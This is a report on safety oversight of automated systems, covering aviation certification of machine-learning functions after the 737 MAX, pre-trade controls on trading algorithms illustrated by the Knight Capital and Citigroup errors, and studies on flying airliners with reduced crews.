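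It is harder to tell whether the culture has changed. An expert panel created by the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit to make retaliation harder, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings. The FAA nevertheless renewed the unit's authority for three years from June 2025. That September, it also let Boeing resume issuing some final airworthiness certificates for individual new aircraft, a task the FAA had taken back for the MAX in 2019.

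Congress weakened one of the Act's requirements before it took effect. From December 2022, the requirement would have barred the FAA from certifying any new airliner type without a modern crew-alerting system. The 737 lacked one because versions of older designs do not have to meet every newer rule, and the FAA had accepted Boeing's argument that full compliance would be impractical. Boeing's chief executive said the company might cancel the largest version, the MAX 10, if Congress kept the requirement. Pilots at American Airlines opposed an exemption, while Boeing argued that similar cockpits across all MAX versions were safer.

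Congress exempted the remaining MAX versions but required a further check on the vane readings and a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. Airlines must fit both to existing MAX aircraft within three years of the MAX 10's certification.

Europe may go further with airliners that EASA has already certified. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) includes a new task to make them meet the current alerting standard "to the maximum extent possible". The task has only just begun, and its effect will depend largely on how EASA interprets "possible".

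### Why machine learning strains the method

MCAS followed a simple rule that any Boeing engineer could have written down. Machine learning is harder to approve because developers do not write the rules. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists camera systems that detect other aircraft or guide a landing among machine learning's uses in aviation. Because no programmer can specify what every runway looks like in every light, developers train a neural network on labelled pictures, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it recognises runways reliably. An inspector can read every weight and still not know how the network distinguishes a runway from a motorway beside the airport.

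This breaks the chain from requirement to code that DO-178C depends on. In a neural network the link is "statistical rather than deterministic", according to an EASA study quoted in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026). According to the same paper, the network's behaviour comes from the training process and the weights, which the requirements don't specify. Once a developer freezes the weights, a network normally gives the same answer to the same picture every time, and is in that sense deterministic. The difficulty is showing that it will also give a good answer to a picture that nobody tested.

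EASA has responded by extending certification to the data and the training. Its "W-shaped" process takes the usual sequence of requirements, design and tests and adds stages for training the model and verifying what it has learned. Developers must also define the conditions in which the system may operate, estimate how well its performance carries over to new data, and show that it stays stable in rare cases. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) explains that a large test set is not enough because no finite number of tests can cover every possible input.

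The evidence needed can grow very quickly as the number of operating conditions rises. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA suggests dividing the operating conditions into small boxes and checking that there is enough data in each. If a landing camera depends on ten conditions, such as distance, height, cloud and the angle of the sun, and the developer divides each into ten bands, there are ten billion boxes. Two more conditions would make a trillion. Many combinations will be impossible or unimportant, but the developer has to justify leaving them out.

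Mathematical proof can replace some of this testing. Researchers used a tool called Reluplex to prove ten properties of early neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. A proof covers every input within its scope, which no test can do. But people still have to choose which properties to prove, and a proof that MCAS followed its specification would not have prevented either crash.

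### EASA's proposals and the FAA's roadmap

EASA's first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07 of November 2025, covers systems that assist people or work with them (Levels 1 and 2 on EASA's scale), and its requirements are meant to apply across aviation. Four parts matter most for the people in the cockpit:

- **Assurance:** Developers must show that the system works safely within defined conditions, and that their data represents those conditions. They may not let a safety-related system keep learning in service, so any retraining has to happen offline and go through a controlled update.
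- **Explainability:** Users must get enough information about the system's purpose, limits and outputs to do their jobs. The right amount depends on the situation, since a pilot has less time to read an explanation than an accident investigator.
- **Human factors:** The design must give people a workable role, with suitable training, alerts and means of taking over.
- **Monitoring:** Organisations must measure performance in service, detect when it deteriorates and keep records for investigators.

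EASA originally planned a three-month consultation, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA still had to respond to them in September. EASA expects to issue the final specifications in 2027.

EASA's second proposal will apply these general requirements to particular areas of aviation. EASA's plan scheduled consultation on it for the first quarter of 2026, but in September Ryan still described it as forthcoming. The second proposal also needs more steps than the first, because the European Commission has to adopt changes to the binding regulations. The plan schedules that for 2027 as well, which now looks ambitious.

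Developers don't have to wait for the rules. According to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), the agency was already applying its AI guidance to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for novel features of a particular design. The European standards body EUROCAE has also been working with industry on ED-324, a technical standard for machine learning with a target date of December 2026.

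The FAA has moved more slowly towards formal rules. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in summer 2024, sets out principles and planned work but creates no requirements. It distinguishes AI that finishes learning before use from AI that keeps learning during use, and treats the safety of the second as much harder to assure. It proposes starting with low-risk uses and building on existing rules and industry standards. It tells engineers not to describe AI as if it were a person, so that responsibility stays with the people who design and use it.

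An American manufacturer must therefore still satisfy the ordinary airworthiness rules and agree with the FAA, project by project, on what evidence will be sufficient. The FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, are trying to keep their approaches from diverging. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the agencies said their leaders would regularly review joint work on certification and flight-deck automation.

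Both agencies' approaches still rely on the assumption about pilots. Suppose a landing camera mistakes a taxiway for the runway once in 100,000 approaches. Its developer could argue that the error is only "major" because the crew will look out of the window and go around. That may be true on a clear day, but the experiments on automation bias suggest that people are least likely to check advice that has been right thousands of times. EASA asks whether the human role is realistic in abnormal operations, and Boeing's tests did not establish this. To test it properly, developers would have to use ordinary line pilots who don't know when the system will fail.

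A similar assumption applies to AI tools used on the ground. EASA says a tool might not need formal approval if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. An engineer who only skims a plausible AI-written safety analysis has not done this, though an auditor might find it hard to tell that the check was incomplete.

### What pilots and manufacturers object to

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, wants a stricter limit than EASA has proposed. It considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical work if people cannot understand or trace how they reach their outputs. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the association also warns against rules that would give AI even limited operational authority, and says AI must meet the same standards as other aircraft systems.

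EASA agrees with the pilots if "the same standards" means the same level of safety. But if it means tracing every line of code to a requirement, no neural network could pass, and the pilots' position amounts to a ban on using them for critical functions. Such a ban could mean losing safety benefits, because a camera that spots an aircraft on the runway might prevent a collision even if nobody can fully explain how it recognises one. For now, EASA is compromising by limiting how critical an AI function can be.

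The MAX case supports the pilots' demand for openness but not necessarily their focus on AI. MCAS was completely traceable, but the Lion Air crews couldn't understand what it was doing because Boeing had not told them it existed. An explainable design helps pilots only if they get the explanation in time to use it. The Spanish company Kairós is trying to provide such explanations with a decision aid that was a finalist in an EASA competition in September 2026. The aid is meant to show crews how it compares their options and where it is uncertain. The company says the pilot remains the decision-maker, according to Ryan.

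Manufacturers worry more about the cost of the evidence. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* calls proof of complete coverage "a significant engineering hurdle", and small companies may find it hardest to afford the data and testing. EASA says the effort should be proportionate to the risk and to how far people rely on the system, which seems reasonable for a tool that suggests radio frequencies. For a system that can move the flight controls, the MAX is a reason to be wary of reducing that effort because of a low hazard rating, particularly if the manufacturer chose the rating and assumed that the pilots would cope.

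## Testing trading algorithms and limiting their orders

No regulator certifies trading algorithms, so the firms that use them have to test them and limit their orders. Many of the rules concern pre-trade controls, which are automatic checks that can reject an order before it reaches the market. These checks work as fast as the algorithm and don't need anyone watching, but people have to decide where to put them and how strict to make them. Poor decisions of this kind cost Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012 and let Citigroup sell $1.4 billion of shares by mistake in 2022.

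### The US Market Access Rule

Before 2010, some US brokers let customers such as hedge funds send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identification code, without the broker checking them first. Traders called this "naked" access. The broker was legally responsible for every order but might not know what the customer was sending. The SEC (2010) calculated that a faulty algorithm could send $720 million of orders if nobody noticed for two minutes.

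The SEC responded in November 2010 by adopting Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule. It covers broker-dealers that trade directly on an exchange or an alternative trading system (a private trading venue), whether for themselves or for customers. It also covers broker-dealers that run an alternative trading system and give non-broker-dealers direct access to it. The rule applies to shares, options, exchange-traded funds, bonds and security-based swaps.

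Under the rule, a firm must set a credit limit for each customer and a capital limit for itself, and its systems must reject orders that would exceed them. If a broker allows a fund $50 million and the fund already has $45 million of positions and open orders, the system should reject an order for another $10 million. Open orders need to count towards the limit, because a fast algorithm could otherwise send thousands of them before the first trade appeared in the firm's records.

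The firm's systems must also reject orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is abnormal or they seem to duplicate earlier orders. The systems must check orders both individually and over short periods, since many small orders can do as much damage as one huge one. Other checks keep out unauthorised users and block trades in securities that the firm or customer is not allowed to trade.

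The broker must keep the controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so a hedge fund cannot set its own limits, and a broker cannot simply accept the fund's assurance that its software will catch errors. As a narrow exception, a broker may assign particular checks to a customer that is a registered broker-dealer if that customer is better placed to carry them out, for example because it deals with the final investor.

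At least once a year, the broker must review whether the controls work and document the review. Its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place.

The rule ended naked access. It also makes responsibility easy to trace, because the broker whose code is on the order is responsible for it, whether a person, an algorithm or an AI agent composed it. The SEC requires controls to be "reasonably designed" but sets no numerical limits, so each firm chooses its own and has to defend them if an examiner asks. The rule also does not specify how a firm should test an algorithm before using it.

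### RTS 6 in the EU and Britain

European law is more specific about testing. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually known as RTS 6, sets out what an investment firm must do before and after it deploys a trading algorithm. Britain kept the regulation after Brexit.

Under Article 5, the firm needs a clear method for developing and testing its algorithms. A person designated by senior management must authorise each deployment and each substantial update. The firm must also record who made every material change, who approved it and when. These duties apply to algorithms that lead to orders being executed. An algorithm that only picks investments for people to trade by hand is exempt from most of them.

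Article 7 requires the firm to test in an environment separate from its live systems, so that a faulty algorithm cannot send real orders. The tests should show that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways and that it keeps working in stressed markets. Article 8 requires the firm to set limits before the algorithm goes live. These cover the number of securities and venues the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, and the size of its positions. The European Commission wanted these limits to be cautious at first, because an algorithm can behave differently in a real market than in a test.

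Article 9 requires a yearly self-assessment and validation. The risk management function writes the report, internal auditors check it if the firm has any, and senior management approves it. As part of this exercise, Article 10 requires stress tests at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. The test is therefore less demanding after a calm six months, and a market crisis may well bring more than double the recent peak.

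Article 15 lists the checks on each order. Firms must have price collars, which reject orders too far from a reference price, and limits on the value of an order, the number of shares in it and the number of messages sent. They also need an execution throttle, which disables a strategy after it has repeated itself a set number of times. The strategy stays off until a designated staff member turns it back on. A separate article requires a kill switch to cancel open orders.

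A firm may override its controls to send a blocked order only in exceptional circumstances and only for that specific trade. The risk management function must verify the request and a designated person must authorise it, so the trader who placed the order cannot release it alone.

RTS 6 gives a supervisor much more to inspect than the American rule does. But like the American rule, it lets the firm choose the most important numbers, so a firm can have every required control and still set the limits too high to be useful.

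In 2015 the CFTC proposed an approach closer to Europe's for US futures markets, with detailed rules on pre-trade controls, testing and the registration of some trading firms. Many firms objected, especially to a provision that would have let the agency see their source code without a subpoena. In 2020 the agency withdrew the proposal and adopted three short principles. These require futures exchanges to guard against disruption from electronic trading, but largely let the exchanges choose how. Principles are easier to keep up to date than detailed rules, but they give examiners fewer specific requirements to enforce against a particular trading firm.

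### Knight Capital's forgotten code

In 2012 Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settled enforcement order, the firm wrote new software that summer so its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders. The software went into an order router, which splits each customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to the market.

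The new code reused an on-off setting that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on its servers. The function originally counted the shares it had bought or sold, so that it stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

In late July 2012, a technician copied the new code to the router's servers but missed one of the eight. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server received orders with the reused setting switched on and ran Power Peg instead of the new code, and Power Peg no longer had the counter that would have stopped it.

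Over the next 45 minutes, the router turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades for 397 million shares. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but did not own. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%.

From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on this warning in the hour and a half before the market opened.

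Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened. The account holding it had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or raise an alarm when the account passed it, and the screen's figures lagged when trading was heavy. Knight's unwanted positions grew by almost $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic block at $2 million would have tripped almost at once.

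Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. They guessed that the new code was to blame and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly. Those servers then began to run Power Peg as well. The SEC concluded that Knight had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

Knight lost more than $460 million and merged with another trading firm, GETCO, the following year. In October 2013 it agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, without admitting or denying most of the findings, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule. The penalty was less than 3% of the trading loss, so it can't have added much to Knight's incentive to be careful.

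The rule had been in force for about a year by then, and Knight believed it was complying. Its compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls in 2011 and decided they were sufficient. The department mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 another part of the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million by trading on leftover test data, and Knight fixed that problem without looking for similar ones elsewhere.

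The chief executive's certificate, signed in March 2012, was also defective. It stated that Knight had "processes" for complying with the rule, not that the controls complied, which the SEC accepted was a drafting error. Better wording would not have helped Knight, because the chief executive sincerely thought the controls were adequate. A certificate makes a senior person answerable and may prompt that person to ask harder questions, but it is reliable only if the review behind it is sound.

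RTS 6 might have helped. It requires a person designated by senior management to review material changes before they go live, and its execution throttle should stop a strategy that keeps repeating itself. But a reviewer who read the new code without checking the servers would have missed the problem. The surest protection would have been a simple comparison of the orders leaving the router with the orders that had come in, which Knight did not have. ESMA now expects this of EU firms. When an algorithm splits a large order, the firm should check that the pieces do not add up to more than the original, to catch loops of this kind.

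### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Whereas Knight's problem began with software, Citigroup's began when a trader in London typed a number into the wrong box on the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain. The trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a customer's trade. The shares were to be sold as a basket, which is a group of orders for many different shares sent together.

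According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

The trader checked the total before going on, but looked at a field that relied on an outside price feed. The feed was unavailable, so the system used a price of minus 1 and displayed a value of minus 58 million, which the trader expected to see for a sale. Other fields on the same screen displayed the correct value.

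A box with 711 warnings then appeared. It showed only 18 lines at a time, and the trader could dismiss it without scrolling through the rest. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of the warnings were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The others were soft blocks, which a trader can override. The trader overrode all of these at once, and the system cancelled only the orders with hard blocks.

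One of the soft blocks should have shown the total value of the basket, but because of the missing market data, it showed a message that the value could not be found. The missing data had therefore weakened two checks that were supposed to back each other up. Aircraft engineers worry about this kind of shared failure when they fit two sensors.

The remaining basket went to an algorithm that spreads a sale over the day in line with trading volume. The table shows how the basket moved through the bank's checks.

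| Check | Did it rely on attention? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Value on the order screen | Yes | The trader saw the expected figure, which was wrong |
| Soft blocks | Yes | The trader overrode all of them |
| Hard blocks on single orders | No | The system cancelled 58 orders worth $248 billion |
| Final confirmation box | Yes | The trader clicked "OK" on a total of about $196 billion |
| Checks on entry to the algorithm | No | The system rejected seven orders worth $7 billion |
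| Alerts about 284 large orders | Yes | The desk on duty did not escalate them |
| Suspensions during trading | No | The system suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion |
| The bank's risk screen | Yes | The trader noticed the error and cancelled the rest |

The first two automatic stages blocked $255 billion, and $189 billion reached the algorithm. It had sold $1.4 billion, some 24 times the intended amount, by the time the trader cancelled everything about 14 minutes after placing the order. A leading index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the start of the selling, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

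The automatic checks did the most to limit the mistaken selling, though partly by luck. The algorithm rejected seven orders on entry because of missing data and markets closed for the holiday, not because of the orders' size. It also sold gradually, at about $100 million a minute, which gave the trader time to notice that the risk screen showed a large and growing short position instead of a long one.

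That last check did rely on attention, and it ended the incident. The trader was looking at an independent figure and had a clear idea of what it should be, neither of which was true of the warning box. Still, the intended $58 million basket was below the bank's $100 million warning level, so it should not have set off any warning about its total size. The long list of warnings was a clue that something was wrong, and the confirmation box was a clearer one, because it showed a total more than 3,000 times what the trader meant to sell.

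### Limits that were missing or too high

Since 2013, Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard block that automatically stopped any basket above a set total value, which was $4 billion by 2022. The bank had never extended this block to its European desk. The FCA concluded that the block would have prevented the incident.

Other limits were too loose. The London desk's hard block on a single stock was $2 billion, about 34 times the value of the basket the trader meant to sell. Another control suspended trading in a stock if its price had moved too far since the order arrived. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and did not review it again until after the incident. The control suspended only eight orders. The FCA found that at 5% it would have suspended more, and the bank would have sold less.

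Within two weeks, Citigroup added the $4 billion block, cut the limit for a single stock to $250 million, returned the price threshold to 5% and began to block orders that were too large compared with a stock's usual daily trading. The speed of these changes suggests that neither cost nor technical difficulty had prevented them earlier. More probably, nobody had been responsible for comparing the two desks or for asking whether an emergency setting still made sense.

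However, a $4 billion hard block would not catch every expensive mistake. It would have let through an accidental basket of $1.4 billion, the amount Citigroup ended up selling. A bank that handles very large customer trades has to set its hard blocks high enough to allow them, so it still needs warnings for errors below that level, and those warnings have to be hard to ignore.

ESMA recommends that traders should have to take an active step to override a soft block, such as retyping the order details. This is better than a single click, but the London trader might have typed 58 million into the same wrong field again. Asking for the total value in dollars and comparing it with the system's own figure would probably have worked better. If the system cannot calculate a value because data is missing, refusing the order is safer.

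More fundamentally, the PRA found that Citigroup tested its systems one at a time and did not follow a trade from the order screen through the algorithm to the exchange. Testing the whole chain with a deliberately absurd order could have revealed the missing block before a real mistake did. It might also have shown what the trader would see when the price feed was down.

The PRA and Citigroup's own auditors had also been criticising the bank's trading controls since 2018. In May 2018, a different desk lost $2.7 million when one of a matched pair of orders reached an exchange without the other. Citigroup fixed most of the problems its auditors had identified and kept the PRA informed, but four years later the London desk still had no limit on the total value of a basket.

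In May 2024 the FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the PRA, described the PRA's fine as the regulator's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules. Together the fines exceeded the bank's trading loss, whereas Knight's penalty was a small fraction of its loss.

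### What supervisors find when they look

Enforcement cases are unrepresentative because they involve firms whose controls have already failed. Reviews of ordinary firms suggest that they handle order limits better than testing and paperwork.

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls. Many ran the checks on an internal server, so an order that breached a limit could not leave the firm. The firms generally introduced new algorithms slowly, and some began with small pilot trades that staff watched closely. Self-assessments had improved since the FCA's previous review in 2018.

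The weaknesses were mostly in the parts of RTS 6 that depend on people. Some firms' self-assessments left out whole topics, such as outsourced technology. At some firms, nobody had clear responsibility for the controls, or compliance staff did not understand the algorithms well enough to challenge the traders. Some simulations were too simple or covered too few market conditions. Firms that bought algorithms relied on the suppliers to test them, and some knew little about how the suppliers had developed them.

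The FCA based these findings on documents, a data request and meetings, and does not describe sending test orders through the firms' systems. Knight's controls might have looked adequate in a review like this, since its own compliance department had examined and approved them. The sample was small and did not include banks with trading desks like Citigroup's.

The EU's evidence covers more countries but is less detailed. After Citigroup's sale set off the flash crash of May 2022, ESMA and the national authorities sent questionnaires to a sample of firms. ESMA (2024) then announced a joint supervisory exercise on pre-trade controls, which the authorities carried out in 2024. Most firms had built the controls into their trading and risk management, but practices were "often divergent and not always robust", according to Mondo Visione's *ESMA Finds Convergence Opportunities For Pre-Trade Controls*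 (2025). ESMA did not disclose how many firms fell short or how badly.

ESMA responded to those findings in a February 2026 briefing, and several of its recommendations seem to reflect lessons from Citigroup and Knight. Firms should apply limits to the original order as well as to the smaller orders it is split into. They should involve risk and compliance staff in setting hard blocks, justify the limits with data and review them regularly. A block does not count as hard if a trader or trading desk can override it, and traders should not be able to avoid one by splitting up a large order. Firms should test the controls before using them, and again after a major market change or any sign that the controls are not working.

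In the United States, FINRA has described similar problems in its annual oversight reports. Its examiners have repeatedly found firms that lacked preset limits or checks for duplicate orders on some trading venues, particularly for bonds. Other firms could not explain why their limits were reasonable. Some raised a customer's limit during the day without proper approval, or failed to restore it afterwards, much as Citigroup left its pandemic setting in place for two years.

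Pre-trade controls would be easier to judge if regulators published how often the controls stop genuine mistakes. ESMA expects firms to count how often each control is triggered and to use the figures when they review their limits, but it does not ask them to publish the results. A control that never triggers may be set too high, and traders may get used to clicking through one that triggers all day. Without published figures, outsiders can't tell which problem is more common.

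### Algorithms that keep changing

Machine learning makes the testing duties harder to apply. RTS 6 requires new tests after a substantial change, which is straightforward when a programmer rewrites a rule. A firm that retrains a model every week may make only a small change each time, yet after a year the model could behave quite differently from the one the designated person authorised. ESMA warns firms about this drift and suggests that they consider retesting when they retrain a model, but it does not specify how much drift is acceptable.

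ESMA also expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, and to take AI-generated trading signals into account when they set their limits. A complex model may be hard to explain, but a limit on order size works whether or not anyone understands why the model placed the order. Such limits offer less protection in aviation, where a landing system's mistake may be dangerous even if the system stays within its normal range of movement.

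A model that buys the wrong shares in ordinary amounts at ordinary prices will pass every check on individual orders, and may keep buying for hours before it reaches a limit on its total position. Only good testing is likely to catch this kind of error in advance, and the FCA's review suggests that some firms are better at setting limits than at testing.

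## Keeping two pilots in the cockpit

Airline rules require at least two pilots however much of the flight is automated, whereas trading rules let firms decide how many people watch an algorithm. In the United States, Part 121 of the FAA's regulations, which covers the main passenger and cargo airlines, requires two pilots on every flight. The EU rule, as EASA describes it, covers commercial flights in any jet and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Only small turboprops may fly with a single pilot at night or on instruments.

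### What the second pilot does

One pilot flies, which in cruise mostly means managing the autopilot. The other monitors, talks to controllers and reads out checklists. Each also checks what the other does. If a pilot repeats a new heading correctly over the radio but then sets the wrong one in the autopilot, the controller won't hear the mistake, but the other pilot can see it on the display.

A second pilot can also take over if the first is incapacitated. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, put the probability that an airline pilot aged 55 to 65 suddenly and completely collapses at around one in a million. They give no unit, but aviation doctors usually measure this risk per flight hour. A pilot with a 1% chance of collapsing in a given year has roughly that hourly risk. Less severe incapacitation is far more common. Australian investigators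 counted one incapacitation of any severity for about every 34,000 flights by larger airliners between 2010 and 2014, most often from stomach illness.

Aviation doctors use a rule of thumb to justify accepting a one-in-a-million chance per hour that a pilot collapses. A collapse is immediately dangerous only near take-off or landing, which is about a tenth of flight time. In simulator trials, the other pilot failed to take over safely about once in 100 times. Multiplying the three figures gives one in a billion per hour, the limit that certification sets for a catastrophic failure. With no second pilot on board, a collapse at any point in the flight could be fatal, so automation would have to reduce the risk by a factor of 1,000 to meet the same limit.

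On a Lufthansa flight from Frankfurt to Seville in February 2024, the first officer had a seizure while alone in the cockpit. The captain was in the toilet, and for about ten minutes no pilot was flying the aircraft. The autopilot held it steady, but the captain had to return to get it safely to Madrid.

### Who wants fewer pilots, and what it would save

Manufacturers have proposed two kinds of reduced-crew operations. In *extended minimum-crew operations*, one pilot stays at the controls during cruise while the other sleeps. In *single-pilot operations*, one person flies the whole trip. Airbus and the business-jet maker Dassault have been the main backers of extended minimum-crew operations, and Cathay Pacific worked with Airbus on using them for long-haul flights. Airbus says these operations could reduce fatigue and improve efficiency, according to Aeronaut.media. AviTrader reports that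 Andrea Boiardi, an EASA official, suggested that only the most advanced aircraft would qualify, such as the Airbus A350 and possibly Boeing's 787 and 777X.

The potential saving comes from long flights, which carry three or four pilots so that they can sleep in turns. An airline that could send two pilots instead of three would need a third fewer pilot hours on that route. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated in 2017 that aircraft with no pilots at all could save the industry about $35 billion a year, but that figure is a poor guide to the savings from letting one pilot nap in cruise.

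Rutten and colleagues expected no such savings. They assumed that the legal limits on pilots' working hours would stay the same, so two pilots still could not work the longest flights. Airlines would also have to pay for new equipment, procedures and training. The business case therefore seems to depend on another rule change that lets pilots work longer because they can sleep during the flight. That would create pressure not to wake a colleague early, because if the schedule relied on the nap, cutting it short might mean ending the trip before its destination.

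### How EASA's study judged the risk

EASA commissioned the Dutch and German aerospace research centres, NLR and DLR, to study whether a reduced crew could fly as safely as two pilots. The researchers examined how about 25 scenarios, from routine radio calls to fires, would change if one pilot were resting. They drew on earlier research, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. Minutes published by EASA show that Dassault, Embraer, the FAA, the airline association IATA and pilots' associations sent people to one of the study's workshops.

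Incapacitation is hard to detect without a second pilot. In a 1971 simulation, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that the person beside them was subtly incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could match this across the different kinds of incapacitation. Eye trackers may struggle with sunglasses or poor light. Software that looks for illogical inputs has little to analyze in cruise, when pilots make few inputs. Cabin crew could check every 15 minutes, but they might miss a confused pilot who seems awake, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

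Sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking, can impair judgement for up to 35 minutes, so the pilot at the controls may have to deal with a serious failure alone even after waking the other. A sudden loss of cabin pressure is worse, because the sleeping pilot would have only seconds to wake, understand what is happening and put on a mask.

While one pilot rests, the two cannot cross-check each other. The researchers thought software could check some predictable tasks but found nothing that could replace a colleague's view of an unusual decision. They also noted that the planned rest periods lasted up to two and a half hours, while healthy pilots go a little over two hours between toilet breaks. A pilot who could not wait would have to leave the controls to someone who had just woken up.

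The researchers concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that EASA reached the same view of single-pilot flying in today's cockpits. The researchers did not estimate how many more accidents a reduced crew would have. Manufacturers had told them too little about the systems meant to replace the second pilot for them to judge how well those systems would work. In aviation, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants a change, so the lack of evidence was enough to stop this one.

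### One pilot in the simulator

In the larger of the two experiments, described in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025) put nine crews through two emergencies in an A350 simulator. A passenger became gravely ill in one, and two hydraulic systems failed one after the other in the second. The captain was out of the cockpit when each emergency began. The first officer had to decide when to call for help, and the captain was then supposed to take no part for 15 minutes, to allow for sleep inertia.

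Pilots rated their mental workload from 0 to 10. In the medical emergency, the median was 3.0 while the first officer was alone and 4.0 once both pilots were on duty. In the hydraulic failure, the median was 7.9 alone and 6.8 together. Individual ratings varied widely, and in the hydraulic failure two of the lone pilots gave a 10 and two gave a 0.

The errors are more informative than the ratings. In eight of the 18 runs, the first officer chose a diversion airport before the captain was back on duty, and in four of those the crew later changed it. One pilot headed for Lisbon without noticing that the airport had closed because of strong winds. Another accidentally switched off the autopilot during the hydraulic failure and noticed only because a second alarm went off.

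The 15-minute rule also failed. In 11 of the 18 runs the captain started helping too soon, and several pilots called the rule artificial. A captain is legally responsible for the aircraft and seems unlikely to sit through a double hydraulic failure without helping.

These captains had been waiting in a briefing room or a coffee bar, not sleeping, so the experiment probably understates how hard it is to return to duty after a rest. Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025) did let pilots sleep in a smaller experiment, reported in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of Sleep Inertia"*. They tested five crews in an A320 simulator, starting before dawn. In three of the crews, they woke the resting pilot early and set off an engine fire a few minutes later. These crews completed the emergency actions as quickly as the two whose rest had ended normally. But one of the three woken pilots felt unfit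 to act, so the captain dealt with the fire alone.

During the rest period, the pilots left at the controls reported more fatigue and boredom than before or after it, and several thought they had briefly fallen asleep. A system that lets one pilot sleep in bed could make the other more likely to fall asleep at the controls.

Neither experiment had a control group in which both pilots stayed at the controls throughout. Bailey and colleagues at NASA made that comparison in 2017, with 18 airline crews in a Boeing 737 simulator. Pilots flying alone had a significantly higher workload and rated their own safety and performance lower, but they overcame every failure the researchers gave them. So one good pilot can usually cope, but these studies are all too small to show whether "usually" means 99% of emergencies or 99.99%, a difference that would matter a great deal across millions of flights.

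### What regulators have done since

EASA had begun to change course before the study ended. In January 2025 it postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). According to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*, EASA also folded any new crew rules into its work on "smart cockpits", meaning advanced flight-deck technology, instead of writing rules for reduced crews directly. EASA's 2026 safety plan lists the smart-cockpit task as on hold, so even 2030 looks optimistic. Manufacturers are still developing the technology.

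ICAO's standards tie the smallest permitted crew to each aircraft's flight manual, rather than setting a worldwide minimum of two pilots for airliners. National authorities can require more. In 2022, more than 40 countries asked ICAO to look at what safe single-pilot flying would need, but ICAO does not appear to have adopted a standard for it.

The FAA has kept its two-pilot rule for airlines and shows little interest in changing it, according to Aviation A2Z's *EASA Halts Single Pilot Ops Research Amid Safety and Tech Gaps* (2025). In 2018, Congress dropped a proposal for research into single-pilot cargo flights after pilots' unions fought it.

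Since 1984 the FAA had also granted exemptions that let specially trained pilots fly certain Cessna Citation business jets alone, although the aircraft's certification requires two pilots. FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) ended these exemptions in September 2026, after a review found missing training records, improper tests and some falsified records. Of 14 training providers in one category, 13 had lost their exemptions or failed to get them extended.

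The FAA also found that, when flown by one pilot, these jets had about twice the accident rate of similar Citations certified to the standards for smaller aircraft. The difference may show the value of a cockpit designed for one pilot. It doesn't measure the value of a second pilot, because both groups flew with only one. The rate is also per aircraft, not per hour flown, so heavier use of these jets could explain part of the gap.

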